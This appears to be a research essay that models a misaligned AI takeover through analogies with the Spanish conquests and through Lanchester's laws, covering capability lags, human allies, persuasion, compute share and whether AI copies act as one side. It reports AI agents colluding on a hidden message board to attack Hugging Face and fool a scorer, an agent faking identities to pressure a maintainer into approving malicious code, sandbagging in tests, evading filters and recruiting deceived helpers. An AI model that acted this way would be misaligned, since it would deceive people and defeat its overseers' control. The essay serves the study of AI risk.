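All this assumes that the misaligned AI keeps improving. Training a better successor takes a lot of computing power, which people could cut off once they knew they were under attack. An AI left with only the abilities it had when it escaped would then be in Cortés's position, with the same equipment while the defenders caught up. After $t$ months its edge would be $2^{(L-t)/T}$. The table uses a doubling time of four months.

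| Months since the break | Four-month lag, AI keeps improving | Four-month lag, AI stops improving | Seven-month lag, AI keeps improving | Seven-month lag, AI stops improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.25 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

An AI that cannot improve loses its edge once the lag of four to seven months has passed, so it would have to win, or gather enough allies, before then. Whether it can keep training may therefore matter more than the size of its initial lead. The defenders' systems also have to keep improving. If companies paused their own training in response to an attack, they would lose some of this advantage, unless they already had better systems than the one that escaped.

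Researchers usually measure a doubling in AI capability by task length, so a factor of two in these tables does not mean that one copy of the AI could beat two of the defenders' copies. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Nobody knows how to convert that into military power. Suppose the AI could do 16-hour tasks and the defenders' AI could do eight-hour ones. If breaking into a power company took 12 hours of expert work, the difference might decide whether an attack succeeded. If it took two hours, both systems could probably do it, and the longer horizon would add little.

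### How far behind the defenders are

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. In May, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated 4.2 months. It used METR's stricter version of the measure, which requires success 80% of the time. Four months is therefore a reasonable figure for the example, though perhaps slightly slow. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which leading models had reached by the spring, so the more recent pace is uncertain.

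The best available figures for the lag compare closed models with *open-weight* ones, whose trained weights anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single capability index. On that index, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier.

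The lag looks longer in some areas that matter more for a conflict. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. They trail by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, so the longer lag is not limited to hacking. Developers may also tune their models to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although poor service from the companies that host open models may inflate the gap on private tests.

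The lag could be longer even by Epoch's own numbers. The average gap on its index was eight points, and in September Epoch estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, an eight-point rise takes nearly seven months. With a four-month doubling time, a seven-month lag would mean a 3.4-fold edge.

But an open-weight model is only a stand-in for what defenders have. A government or company that can use the best closed models has no lag behind anything on sale. It may still lag behind models that developers are testing internally, and a misaligned AI might first appear among those. A hospital may take a year to install a security update, however quickly an AI finds the flaw. The defenders' lag is the time until a fix is in place, which depends only partly on how capable their models are.

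The lag can also help defenders. If a closed model discovers a new vulnerability in common software and its developer shares the finding, people have perhaps half a year to fix it before anyone can download a model with similar skills. This helps against human criminals using open-weight models, but not against a misaligned AI that is itself the leading system.

### Learning from attempts that fail

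By 1536 Manco understood how to fight the Spaniards, but the Incas had already lost their capital, many of their provinces and their last undisputed ruler. Defenders can only learn from a defeat they survive, so if the first serious attempt at an AI takeover succeeded, anything people learned about the method would come too late. They would have to learn beforehand, from tests, failed attempts and lesser incidents.

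AI developers have an advantage over the Aztecs and Incas because they can run the same model thousands of times under controlled conditions, study its mistakes and train it differently. Lautaro had to learn about horses as a captive. How much this helps developers depends on whether the model behaves in a test as it would in a real conflict. Unlike the Spaniards who first fought Tlaxcala, a misaligned AI might have a reason to hide its abilities by doing badly in a test.

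The incidents disclosed in 2026 are a small sample of how quickly developers learn in practice. OpenAI took about a week to conclude that its own agents had probably carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, some of which dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. If an attack can go unnoticed for weeks or months, defenders lose that much of the four to seven months they would otherwise have to catch up.

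OpenAI paused some of its training after the July attack and strengthened its controls. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in one of its training runs got past a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed and stopped the run. This is some evidence that detection had become faster, but also that OpenAI had the same problem as the Aztecs, because closing one route did not close the next. These incidents all happened in tests or training runs, so we can learn little from them about an AI that was deliberately waiting for a better chance.

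## Whether human collaborators count as part of the AI's side

An AI that tried to take over would probably need people at first, if only to keep its computers running. Its force ratio depends heavily on whether those people count as part of its side. The Spaniards' ratio at Tenochtitlan likewise depends on whether we count their tens of thousands of allies.

### Two ways of counting

A *coalition count* includes the allies in the conqueror's force. In the middle of Kokotajlo's ranges for the final siege, 1,000 Spaniards and 140,000 allies faced 190,000 defenders. The defenders outnumbered this combined force by 1.35 to one, so under Lanchester's linear law each attacker needed only a slight edge.

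A *core count* excludes the Spaniards' allies. By that count, each of the 1,000 Spaniards had to achieve as much as 190 defenders. Swords and horses could not provide an edge that large, so the edge has to include the ability to win allies.

The two counts are consistent. If $S$ is the number of Spaniards, $A$ the number of allies and $D$ the number of defenders, then

$$\frac{D}{S} = \frac{S+A}{S} \times \frac{D}{S+A}$$

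Recruiting made the Spanish force 141 times larger, and each member of the enlarged force then needed a 1.35-fold fighting edge. Multiplying the two gives about 190.

It is a mistake to combine a force ratio based on the core count with an edge based on the coalition count. Anyone who claims that a small band with slightly better weapons beat 190 times its own number leaves out the factor of 141. Kokotajlo avoids this mistake in his essay by crediting diplomacy as well as weapons.

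The core count can also be misleading because it attributes the whole factor of 141 to Cortés, although much of it came from local hatred of the Aztecs. De Soto, for example, found no empire in North America whose enemies might have joined him. An AI with Cortés's diplomatic skill might multiply its force by 141 in one society and hardly at all in another.

### Four tests, applied to Tlaxcala

Whether a group belongs to a conqueror's side depends on four things:

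- **Who commands it.** A conqueror who can decide where the group fights can use it like its own troops.
- **Whether it would fight anyway.** If it would, the conqueror has joined an existing war and needed little skill to recruit it.
- **Whether it can leave.** If it can, the conqueror can rely on its numbers only while victory looks likely.
- **Who gains.** If the group expects to gain most from the victory, the newcomer may be the group's instrument.

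By these tests, Tlaxcala in 1521 was a separate side that shared an enemy with the Spaniards. Its own rulers had chosen the alliance. It had fought the Aztecs for decades and would probably have kept fighting them without the Spaniards, though perhaps not by besieging their capital. It could have left, as other allies did that summer, and it expected to be one of the region's main powers after the war.

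By the end of the century, Tlaxcalans were subjects of the Spanish king and were asking him to respect their autonomy. They could no longer leave the alliance without rebelling. A takeover is incomplete while the conqueror depends on large allied forces that can withdraw.

In an online discussion, Kokotajlo asked why the Spaniards had been able to exploit divisions among the local people and not the other way around, since the Spaniards were divided too. One participant suggested that the exploitation was mutual. The local allies used the Spaniards as a new way to defeat Tenochtitlan, then lost the power struggle among the winners, which some party had to lose. Another participant wondered whether language was a factor, because if nearly all communication went through Malintzin, Cortés's interpreter, local rulers would have found it hard to approach individual Spaniards and turn them against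 him.

Kokotajlo also saw a tension in the idea that the allies did not fear the Spaniards because there were so few of them. If the Spaniards were formidable enough to be worth having as allies, they should also have looked dangerous as future enemies. But the allies could reasonably have valued their help without fearing them, since 1,000 men may be able to break up an enemy army and still be too few to rule a country. The allies could not know how many more Spaniards would come. People helping an AI could likewise underestimate it if they judged it by the number of copies running at the time.

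### An AI's possible helpers

The same tests give different answers for different kinds of human helper.

| Helpers | Who commands them | Would they do it anyway? | Can they leave? | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who know and agree | The AI, as far as they accept its lead | Probably not | Yes, unless it can punish them | Both, if it keeps its promises |
| People it deceives | The AI, without their knowing | Not if they knew the truth | Yes, once they find out | Mostly the AI |
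| People it threatens | The AI, while they believe the threat | No | Only at a high price | The AI |
| States that trade for technology | Their own governments | They would pursue their own rivalries, but without the AI | Yes, until they depend on it | Both, at least at first |
| Operators of data centres and power plants | Their employers | Yes | Yes, but they see no reason to | Their employers and customers, and the AI incidentally |

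States that trade for technology are the closest match to Tlaxcala. They would have their own aims and commanders, and they could change their minds.

The operators are the hardest to classify. An AI would not need to persuade them to help, because they already do the work for wages. Similarly, the people who sent gold to Cajamarca on the captive Atahualpa's orders were obeying their usual ruler. Counting operators as part of the AI's side would exaggerate its strength, because many of them would switch off the machines if a manager told them to, but leaving them out would make the AI look more self-sufficient than it is. How to count them depends on whether people can still recognise the danger and get a genuine order through to them.

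Deceived and threatened people are also unreliable. Deceived people may stop helping as soon as they learn the truth, so the AI would have to become very hard to remove before then. People who obey out of fear have a reason to change sides when the threat weakens. Each defection shrinks the coalition and strengthens its opponents, so a coalition held together by fear could collapse quickly.

### An AI at the centre of a human coalition

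In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, described two ways a misaligned AI could take over. A patient AI could secretly gain control of the computers it runs on and let people go on building data centres, robots and automated weapons for it. It would need them to do little more than carry on with their jobs. An AI in a hurry, perhaps because a newer system was about to replace it, would have to find allies.

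Shulman expects such an AI to start with methods that require a lot of knowledge but little equipment, since it would own almost nothing. It could then threaten individual leaders or whole populations, while also making offers that would appeal most to countries that had fallen behind in AI. Such a country could supply workers and sites for data centres or robot factories, which the AI would control, and receive advanced technology in return. The AI could provide some of the technology immediately so the government could check that it worked. It could also point out that another government might accept if this one refused.

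Shulman uses the conquests as a precedent for AI takeover and explains them along much the same lines as the coalition model. He therefore finds it plausible that "much of the work of subjugating humanity is done by human factions". He takes the analogy from an OpenAI employee, evidently Kokotajlo, so his account doesn't independently support it.

Patel wondered what government "would be stupid enough" to help an AI build robot armies, and hoped that even China or Russia would refuse. He found it easier to imagine an AI posing as a human group and asking for a data centre. Shulman answered, "One might hope that," but he expected the AI to have arguments, for instance that it had never chosen the governments it was supposed to obey, and that it could treat its helpers well while giving up little. It might also bargain better than any human politician and know much more about the people it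 dealt with.

Shulman's scenario needs only one government to accept, so it could still happen if Patel is right about most governments. If ten governments each had an independent 10% chance of accepting, at least one would do so about 65% of the time. Their choices would not be independent, though, because a government that refused could warn the others and threaten any that accepted. The states most likely to accept may also have the least to offer. North Korea, one of Shulman's examples, has far less industry than China, which would have much more to lose.

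Patel then gave an example that partly answers his own doubt. According to Robert Caro's biographies, Lyndon Johnson spent decades persuading conservative Southern politicians that he was on their side. They helped him rise, and as president he did the opposite of what they wanted. Shrewd people can therefore support someone for years and still be wrong about his aims. But Johnson was a fellow Southern politician, and an AI that openly offered a deal would find it harder to win the same trust.

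### How many allies an AI would need

Shulman adds that an AI could manage with fewer allies if it made them stronger. Suppose a fraction $a$ of the world's military strength joins the AI, which makes those forces $m$ times as effective, while everyone else unites against them. If the AI has no significant forces of its own, Lanchester's laws give the smallest share that would win:

$$a > \frac{1}{1+m} \;\; \text{(linear law)}, \qquad a > \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{m}} \;\; \text{(square law)}$$

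| How much more effective the AI makes its allies | Share needed, linear law | Share needed, square law |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times | 20% | 33% |
| 25 times | 4% | 17% |
| 100 times | 1% | 9% |

The last row uses a ratio Shulman recalled from the American-led wars in Iraq, where he thinks the invaders inflicted about 100 times the losses they suffered. He credits much of this to weapons that found and hit their targets more reliably, the kind of improvement that software might provide. But the United States had also spent decades building its aircraft and tanks. An AI that gave a weak state better targeting software would still be working with that state's old equipment, at least until it could build more.

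### Human leaders with AI advisers

In his essay, Kokotajlo imagines AI advising one side in a human war. By the time that side wins, the AI advisers have become the real rulers, and they use the people who obey them to put down those who rebel.

The AI begins such a war as part of a human side. A government commands the army, would have fought its rival anyway and can still switch the AI off. The AI therefore needs hardly any military edge of its own, but it must be useful enough that the government keeps following its advice, and it must retain its influence after the war. This resembles the historian Matthew Restall's account of the conquest of Mexico, in which Tlaxcala used Cortés for its own ends and Spain ended up with the country.

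Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines a different danger, that people will use AI to seize power. Even a dictator now depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could replace them and obeyed only one leader, that leader would no longer need human allies, whereas Cortés could not have won without them.

Forethought describes three routes to such a coup. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal to them alone. They could build a secret loyalty into systems that other people then use. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack or design weapons. In one scenario, an army hurriedly replaces soldiers with robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which comes first if the two conflict.

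All of this assumes AI far more capable than any that existed when the report came out in April 2025, but a coup may not require control of a whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. In those cases, counting every soldier in the country as an opponent would overstate the edge the plotters needed, just as counting the whole Inca population overstates how many people Pizarro's men had to fight at Cajamarca.

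A coup leader could also be mistaken about the AI's loyalty. According to Forethought, a coup carried out with secretly misaligned systems might succeed for a time, until those systems took power themselves. The leader would then have been one of the AI's deceived helpers, and by replacing soldiers and officials would also have removed many of the people who could have stopped the AI. Until the AI refused an order, outsiders might not be able to tell whether the leader or the AI was in command.

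### How persuasive AI is

When Patel brought up propaganda from a superhuman chatbot, Shulman replied that there is "a lot of resistance to persuasion" and that such propaganda would be only one of many tools. There is now good evidence on how well AI persuades strangers in short conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

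In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders had cash incentives. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

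| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points, roughly one and a half times as much as the elite debaters did before coaching. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

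The advantage seems to come from speed. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's messages to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. In the first two experiments, the number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of its persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. Kokotajlo attributed a different advantage to Cortés, who had to judge whom to trust and when he could safely break a promise.

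The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by just under 7 pence, even though their firm had raised money for the charity for years.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. It is unclear whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

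An AI that wanted allies would need much more from people than a change of opinion or a few pence. The Tlaxcalans stayed with Cortés after he had lost hundreds of men and been driven out of the Aztec capital. The study participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and they risked nothing by agreeing. The results suggest that an AI could get many people to listen, and perhaps to do small favours, but not that it could get a government to hand over a data centre.

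### A maintainer who refused

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which supported the persuasion research, accidentally discovered a riskier attempt to influence someone. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 122 test runs in which AI agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In ten runs, the agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

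In the most serious case, an agent proposed a harmful change to a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the change. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. A member of the public who also suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. If the agent had succeeded, the maintainer would have been a deceived helper.

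The conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safeguards that normally block misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible by permitted means, though agents sometimes behaved this way even with the right instructions. In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) again reported no real-world harm, but the August report warns that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

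Later analyses make it less likely that the incident was a fluke. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed one run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

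It is less clear whether the model took its targets to be real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less often.

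All this is better evidence that an AI may try to deceive people into helping than that it would succeed. One refusal reveals little about the success rate, since a maintainer would probably have refused even if one in ten would have approved the code. The agent was also trying to finish an assigned task, not to build a coalition. But this case was closer to an AI seeking real help than the persuasion experiments were, because the maintainer was responsible for the software and had a reason to check.

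The agent had more success with other AI agents. It left public messages offering to cooperate with any that were working on the same challenge and explaining how to use accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them.

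## What to count as an AI's force

Cortés landed with about 500 Spaniards, but an AI's core force has no such obvious unit. Its trained weights can run as a single *copy* (one running instance of the model) or as millions at once, and the same chips can run many slow copies or a few fast ones. We could count the copies, measure how much each one can do, or work out what share of the world's AI computing power they control. These methods can give very different answers for the same system.

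### Headcount

The number of copies that can run at once is the available computing power, $C$, divided by the computing power that one copy needs, $c$. If each copy works $s$ times as fast as a person, then

$$\text{copies} = \frac{C}{c}, \qquad \text{person-equivalents} = s \times \frac{C}{c}$$

Working hours matter too. A copy that runs all week at human speed does as much as 4.2 people with 40-hour weeks.

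In a 2022 Cold Takes post on whether AI could defeat everyone combined, Holden Karnofsky made a well-known estimate of how many copies of an AI its developer could run. He imagined a human-level AI, arriving around 2036, that took $10^{30}$ operations to train and $10^{14}$ operations a second to run. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for $10^{16}$ seconds, or about 300 million years. The developer could instead use it to run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The number also depends on how long training took. If it took three months, the same chips could run over a billion copies at once.

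Karnofsky had to guess both inputs because nobody had built such a system. By October 2025, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) could start from real chips and a real model. In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, they estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion *tokens*, or short pieces of text, a day. They then estimated how many tokens correspond to one person's working day, a figure that depends heavily on the method.

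| What stands for one worker | Amount needed | Workers OpenAI could run |
|---|---|---|
| A person's speed of thought, 380 words a minute for eight hours | 240,000 tokens a day | 80 million |
| What GPT-5 used on software tasks that take people a known time | 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day | 2.4 million to 24 million |
| The estimated computing power of a human brain | $10^{15}$ operations a second | About 100,000 |

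Denain and colleagues combined the two token methods into a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The brain method, which comes from earlier research, gives 100,000. Epoch AI describes that figure as about 500 times smaller than the new estimate, but 7 million is only 70 times larger. The abstract of Denain and colleagues' paper gives "tens of millions" of workers, which fits the 500-fold gap better.

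Seven million is the best recent replacement for Karnofsky's figure. The calculation assumed that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. OpenAI has since bought or rented many more, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it had the equivalent of 1.74 million at the end of 2025. All else equal, that would raise the count to about 11 million. The count is in human working days, so it already includes the AI's speed and long hours. Multiplying it by speed again would count that advantage twice.

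An operator can also run fewer copies at a higher speed. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, gives an example in which 1,000 hypothetical future chips could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The second setup makes each copy 30 times faster but lowers total output by a factor of about 15. The number of copies therefore depends partly on how the operator sets up the chips.

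For 2027, Dean expected a leading company to run around 300,000 copies for AI research at about 20 times human thinking speed, or 6 million person-equivalents. That would take only 6% of its computing power. For late 2027, his summary gives a million copies, but his detailed table gives 600,000. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also discussing 2027, describes millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

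Estimates of "human speed" also differ. Dean's figures imply that people think at 600 words a minute, compared with Epoch AI's 380, so the same AI would look about 1.6 times as fast by Epoch AI's standard as by Dean's.

### Capability

Counting copies as workers does not show what each copy can do. *Capability* is how much one copy achieves at a task compared with a person, and it varies by task. It corresponds to the edge in Lanchester's equations. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person would need, while people can do many things that AI cannot do with any amount of computing power. Adding more copies would not help with those tasks.

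This makes it hard to put a single number on capability, because most projects mix several kinds of task. Suppose copies can do 90% of the work in a project 100 times as fast as people, but the other 10% has to happen at the ordinary human pace. The project then takes

$$\frac{0.9}{100} + 0.1 = 0.109$$

of its original time, so it finishes about nine times sooner. Even infinitely fast copies could only make it ten times faster. Amodei makes a similar concession when he says that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may limit his fast copies.

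The slow tenth of a task matters most when an AI has little time. An AI might plan a factory in an afternoon and still wait months for the concrete and machines. But if it only needs to break into a computer system, there may be no slow part.

### Compute share

*Compute share* is the fraction of the world's AI computing power that a system or group controls. It compares chips with chips, so it doesn't require deciding how many tokens count as one person. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the chips operating at the end of 2025 were equivalent to roughly 16 million H100s. The shares below are Epoch AI's later estimates for five developers, divided by that total.

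| Developer | H100 equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

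Together they come to about 38%. If new chips take six months to start working instead of three, the world total falls to 12 million and the combined share rises to 51%.

An AI that controlled all of OpenAI's chips would face about eight times as much computing power elsewhere. But most of those other chips would be busy with jobs such as choosing what people see on social media. If their owners used only an eighth of them for defence, and ran models as good as the AI, the two sides would be about even.

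A developer's share of computing power is also a loose upper limit on what its own AI controls. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its computing power to serve customers and the rest for research and training. A misaligned AI might be able to direct only a small part of either.

Compute share doesn't account for whether the owners can take the chips back. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Either the developer or the company that owns the hardware could therefore cut an AI off. Cortés did not face this risk, because Velázquez could not disable Cortés's men from Cuba.

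But somebody has to notice first. According to Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could make a company's servers look busy with ordinary work while using them for their own purposes, or get people to rent servers for them.

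Limiting AI to a small share of computing power isn't necessarily safe either. Karnofsky considers a world where people confine human-level AI to a tiny part of the available computing power. Any AI that broke out could then spread to the rest, which Carl Shulman compares to "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Each data centre it captured would add to its force and subtract from its opponents', as a city that changed sides did in Mexico.

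The shares are also changing quickly. In an illustration from Epoch AI's newsletter, the two largest users start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and grow a third faster than everyone else, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Epoch AI doubts that such growth could continue without a large acceleration in chip production.

### A million copies against whom?

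A million AI copies, each as capable as a skilled person but ten times as fast, would do as much work as 10 million skilled people. The copy count and speed are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, but the total is close to Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI. The table compares this total with four groups of people.

| Comparison group | Size | Ratio of the AI's force to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive | 8 billion | 1 to 800 |
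| Working-age people | 5 billion | 1 to 500 |
| Specialists in one field (assumed) | 5 million | 2 to 1 |
| Employees of the leading AI laboratories | About 10,000 | 1,000 to 1 |

The AI is the same in every row, but the last ratio is 800,000 times the first. The choice of comparison group matters even more for an AI than it did for Pizarro at Cajamarca, where the widest count of his opponents was some 500 times the narrowest.

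The choice of which people to count on the human side determines which contest the ratio describes. All 8 billion people would matter if the AI had to govern them, or if any of them could help stop it. If it only had to find flaws in software before people could fix them, only security specialists would count. *Counting AGIs* counts the thousands to tens of thousands of researchers who have driven recent AI progress, because it is about whether AI could speed up its own development. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 is relevant to that question, but it would be a mistake to use it as the odds in a war.

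An AI could also win in one field without winning overall. If it outnumbered the world's security specialists two to one, it would still face power engineers, soldiers and the police, unless its success against the specialists let it disable the others. Pizarro's victory in a single square had wider effects because he captured the Inca emperor, who could give orders to the whole empire.

The specialists would probably have AI tools as well. If those tools made each of the 5 million four times as productive, the specialists would do the work of 20 million, and the ratio would change from 2 to 1 in the AI's favour to 2 to 1 against it.

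These ratios already include speed, so any required edge calculated from them has to exclude it. Lanchester's linear law gives the same result whether speed is counted in the number of fighters or in their effectiveness, as long as it is counted once. Under the square law the choice matters, because a fast copy is still only one target. A million copies that are each ten times as effective have a tenth of the fighting strength of 10 million ordinary fighters. Against 8 billion people, the million copies would need a further edge of 6.4 million, compared with 640,000 for the 10 million fighters. Neither number is a prediction about a real conflict, but counting speed as extra fighters can make an AI's force look ten times stronger than it is under the square law.

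### How copies differ from soldiers

Lanchester's equations model every loss as permanent. Cortés had to wait for another ship to replace a lost soldier, but an AI with spare chips can start a new copy almost immediately. The new copy has all the skills of the old one, though perhaps not its memory of the job, so losing a single copy hardly matters.

An AI could also lose many copies at once, because they depend on data centres that need a lot of power. OpenAI's used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campus in Indiana then provided Anthropic with the equivalent of around 500,000 H100 chips, about two-fifths of all the computing power Anthropic used. A power cut there would have removed more of Anthropic's computing power at once than months of stopping copies one by one. An AI would therefore have to spread its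 copies out or defend a few sites.

Copies of an AI have no bodies. Amodei points out that a model can operate existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer. If no suitable machine is available, it needs people to act for it. Even an AI that could do as much planning as ten million people would need a person or a machine to carry a replacement part into a power station. This weakens an AI less if people have already connected many machines to it, so the same number of copies may become more dangerous as robots and automated weapons spread.

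The defenders could also run copies of an AI, perhaps of the same model they were fighting, whereas the Aztecs could not create more conquistadors to fight for them. Running copies would help the defenders only if those copies followed their orders.

### Whether copies form one side

All three measures assume that the copies work together. The best evidence on this comes from July 2026, when OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

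How united the agents look depends on which ones we count. The 700 were at most a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI had started, but most of the others may never have found the board. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

They also organised themselves without instructions from people. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and for a time sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Some agents took part in experiments that could ruin their own tests, so that the others could learn from the results. Recruiters often sought out agents with little left to lose, so taking part was not always much of a sacrifice. The cooperation was uneven, with duplicated work and some conflicts. According to an excerpt in a LessWrong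 discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, at least one agent refused to take part after recognising that the activity was malicious.

The agents had a strong reason to cooperate because many had accidentally been given impossible tasks. A general way to fool the scoring program would have helped all of them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had already said the agents were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" and without malicious intent. They didn't need to want to take over anything to do this. We also don't know whether they would have kept cooperating if one could have passed only by making another fail.

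Over a thousand agents also shared a mistake. They spent days trying to get around a check on how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. By 13 July they had not found a general way to fool the scorer. A thousand people from different backgrounds might have been more likely to question whether the check existed, though they might also have found it harder to agree on a plan. Since the copies were likely to share errors, counting them overstates how much independent judgement they had.

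Around the start of 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including all the main attack coordinators the investigators had identified. Activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. The investigators don't know why so many stopped together, but this shows how quickly a force of copies can shrink.

OpenAI also says that one internal research model, working under reduced safeguards, did most to drive the incident. The incident therefore provides little evidence about whether AIs from rival companies would cooperate. The contents list of OpenAI's technical report dates the first unexpected communication between agents to May, two months before the attack. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

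The independent investigation has limits too. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read very long records, and did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, although the investigators say it redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. One reader on LessWrong objected that OpenAI should not get full credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. One of the investigators, speaking only for themselves, calls the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

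### Thirty thousand agents and rival groups

Much larger groups of agents now work together with permission. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at "over 30,000". That is about 25 times as many as used the message board at OpenAI. It is also a tiny fraction of Epoch AI's 7 million, partly because it covers only one company's internal work and partly because it counts agents at work rather than human working days.

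These 30,000 agents are a workforce with many separate jobs, and we should count them as one force only if they start to pursue a common aim of their own. Anthropic says that a monitor checks every action before it happens. In August, it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and people see around 50 of them. People would therefore depend almost entirely on automated checks to find out if the agents began to act together.

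Some of these agents may work for the defence. In a sample week in July, about 12% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI-driven research went to safety work. If copies of an AI favoured one another over their instructions, they would weaken that defence, so counting the agents on each side could give a badly wrong answer.

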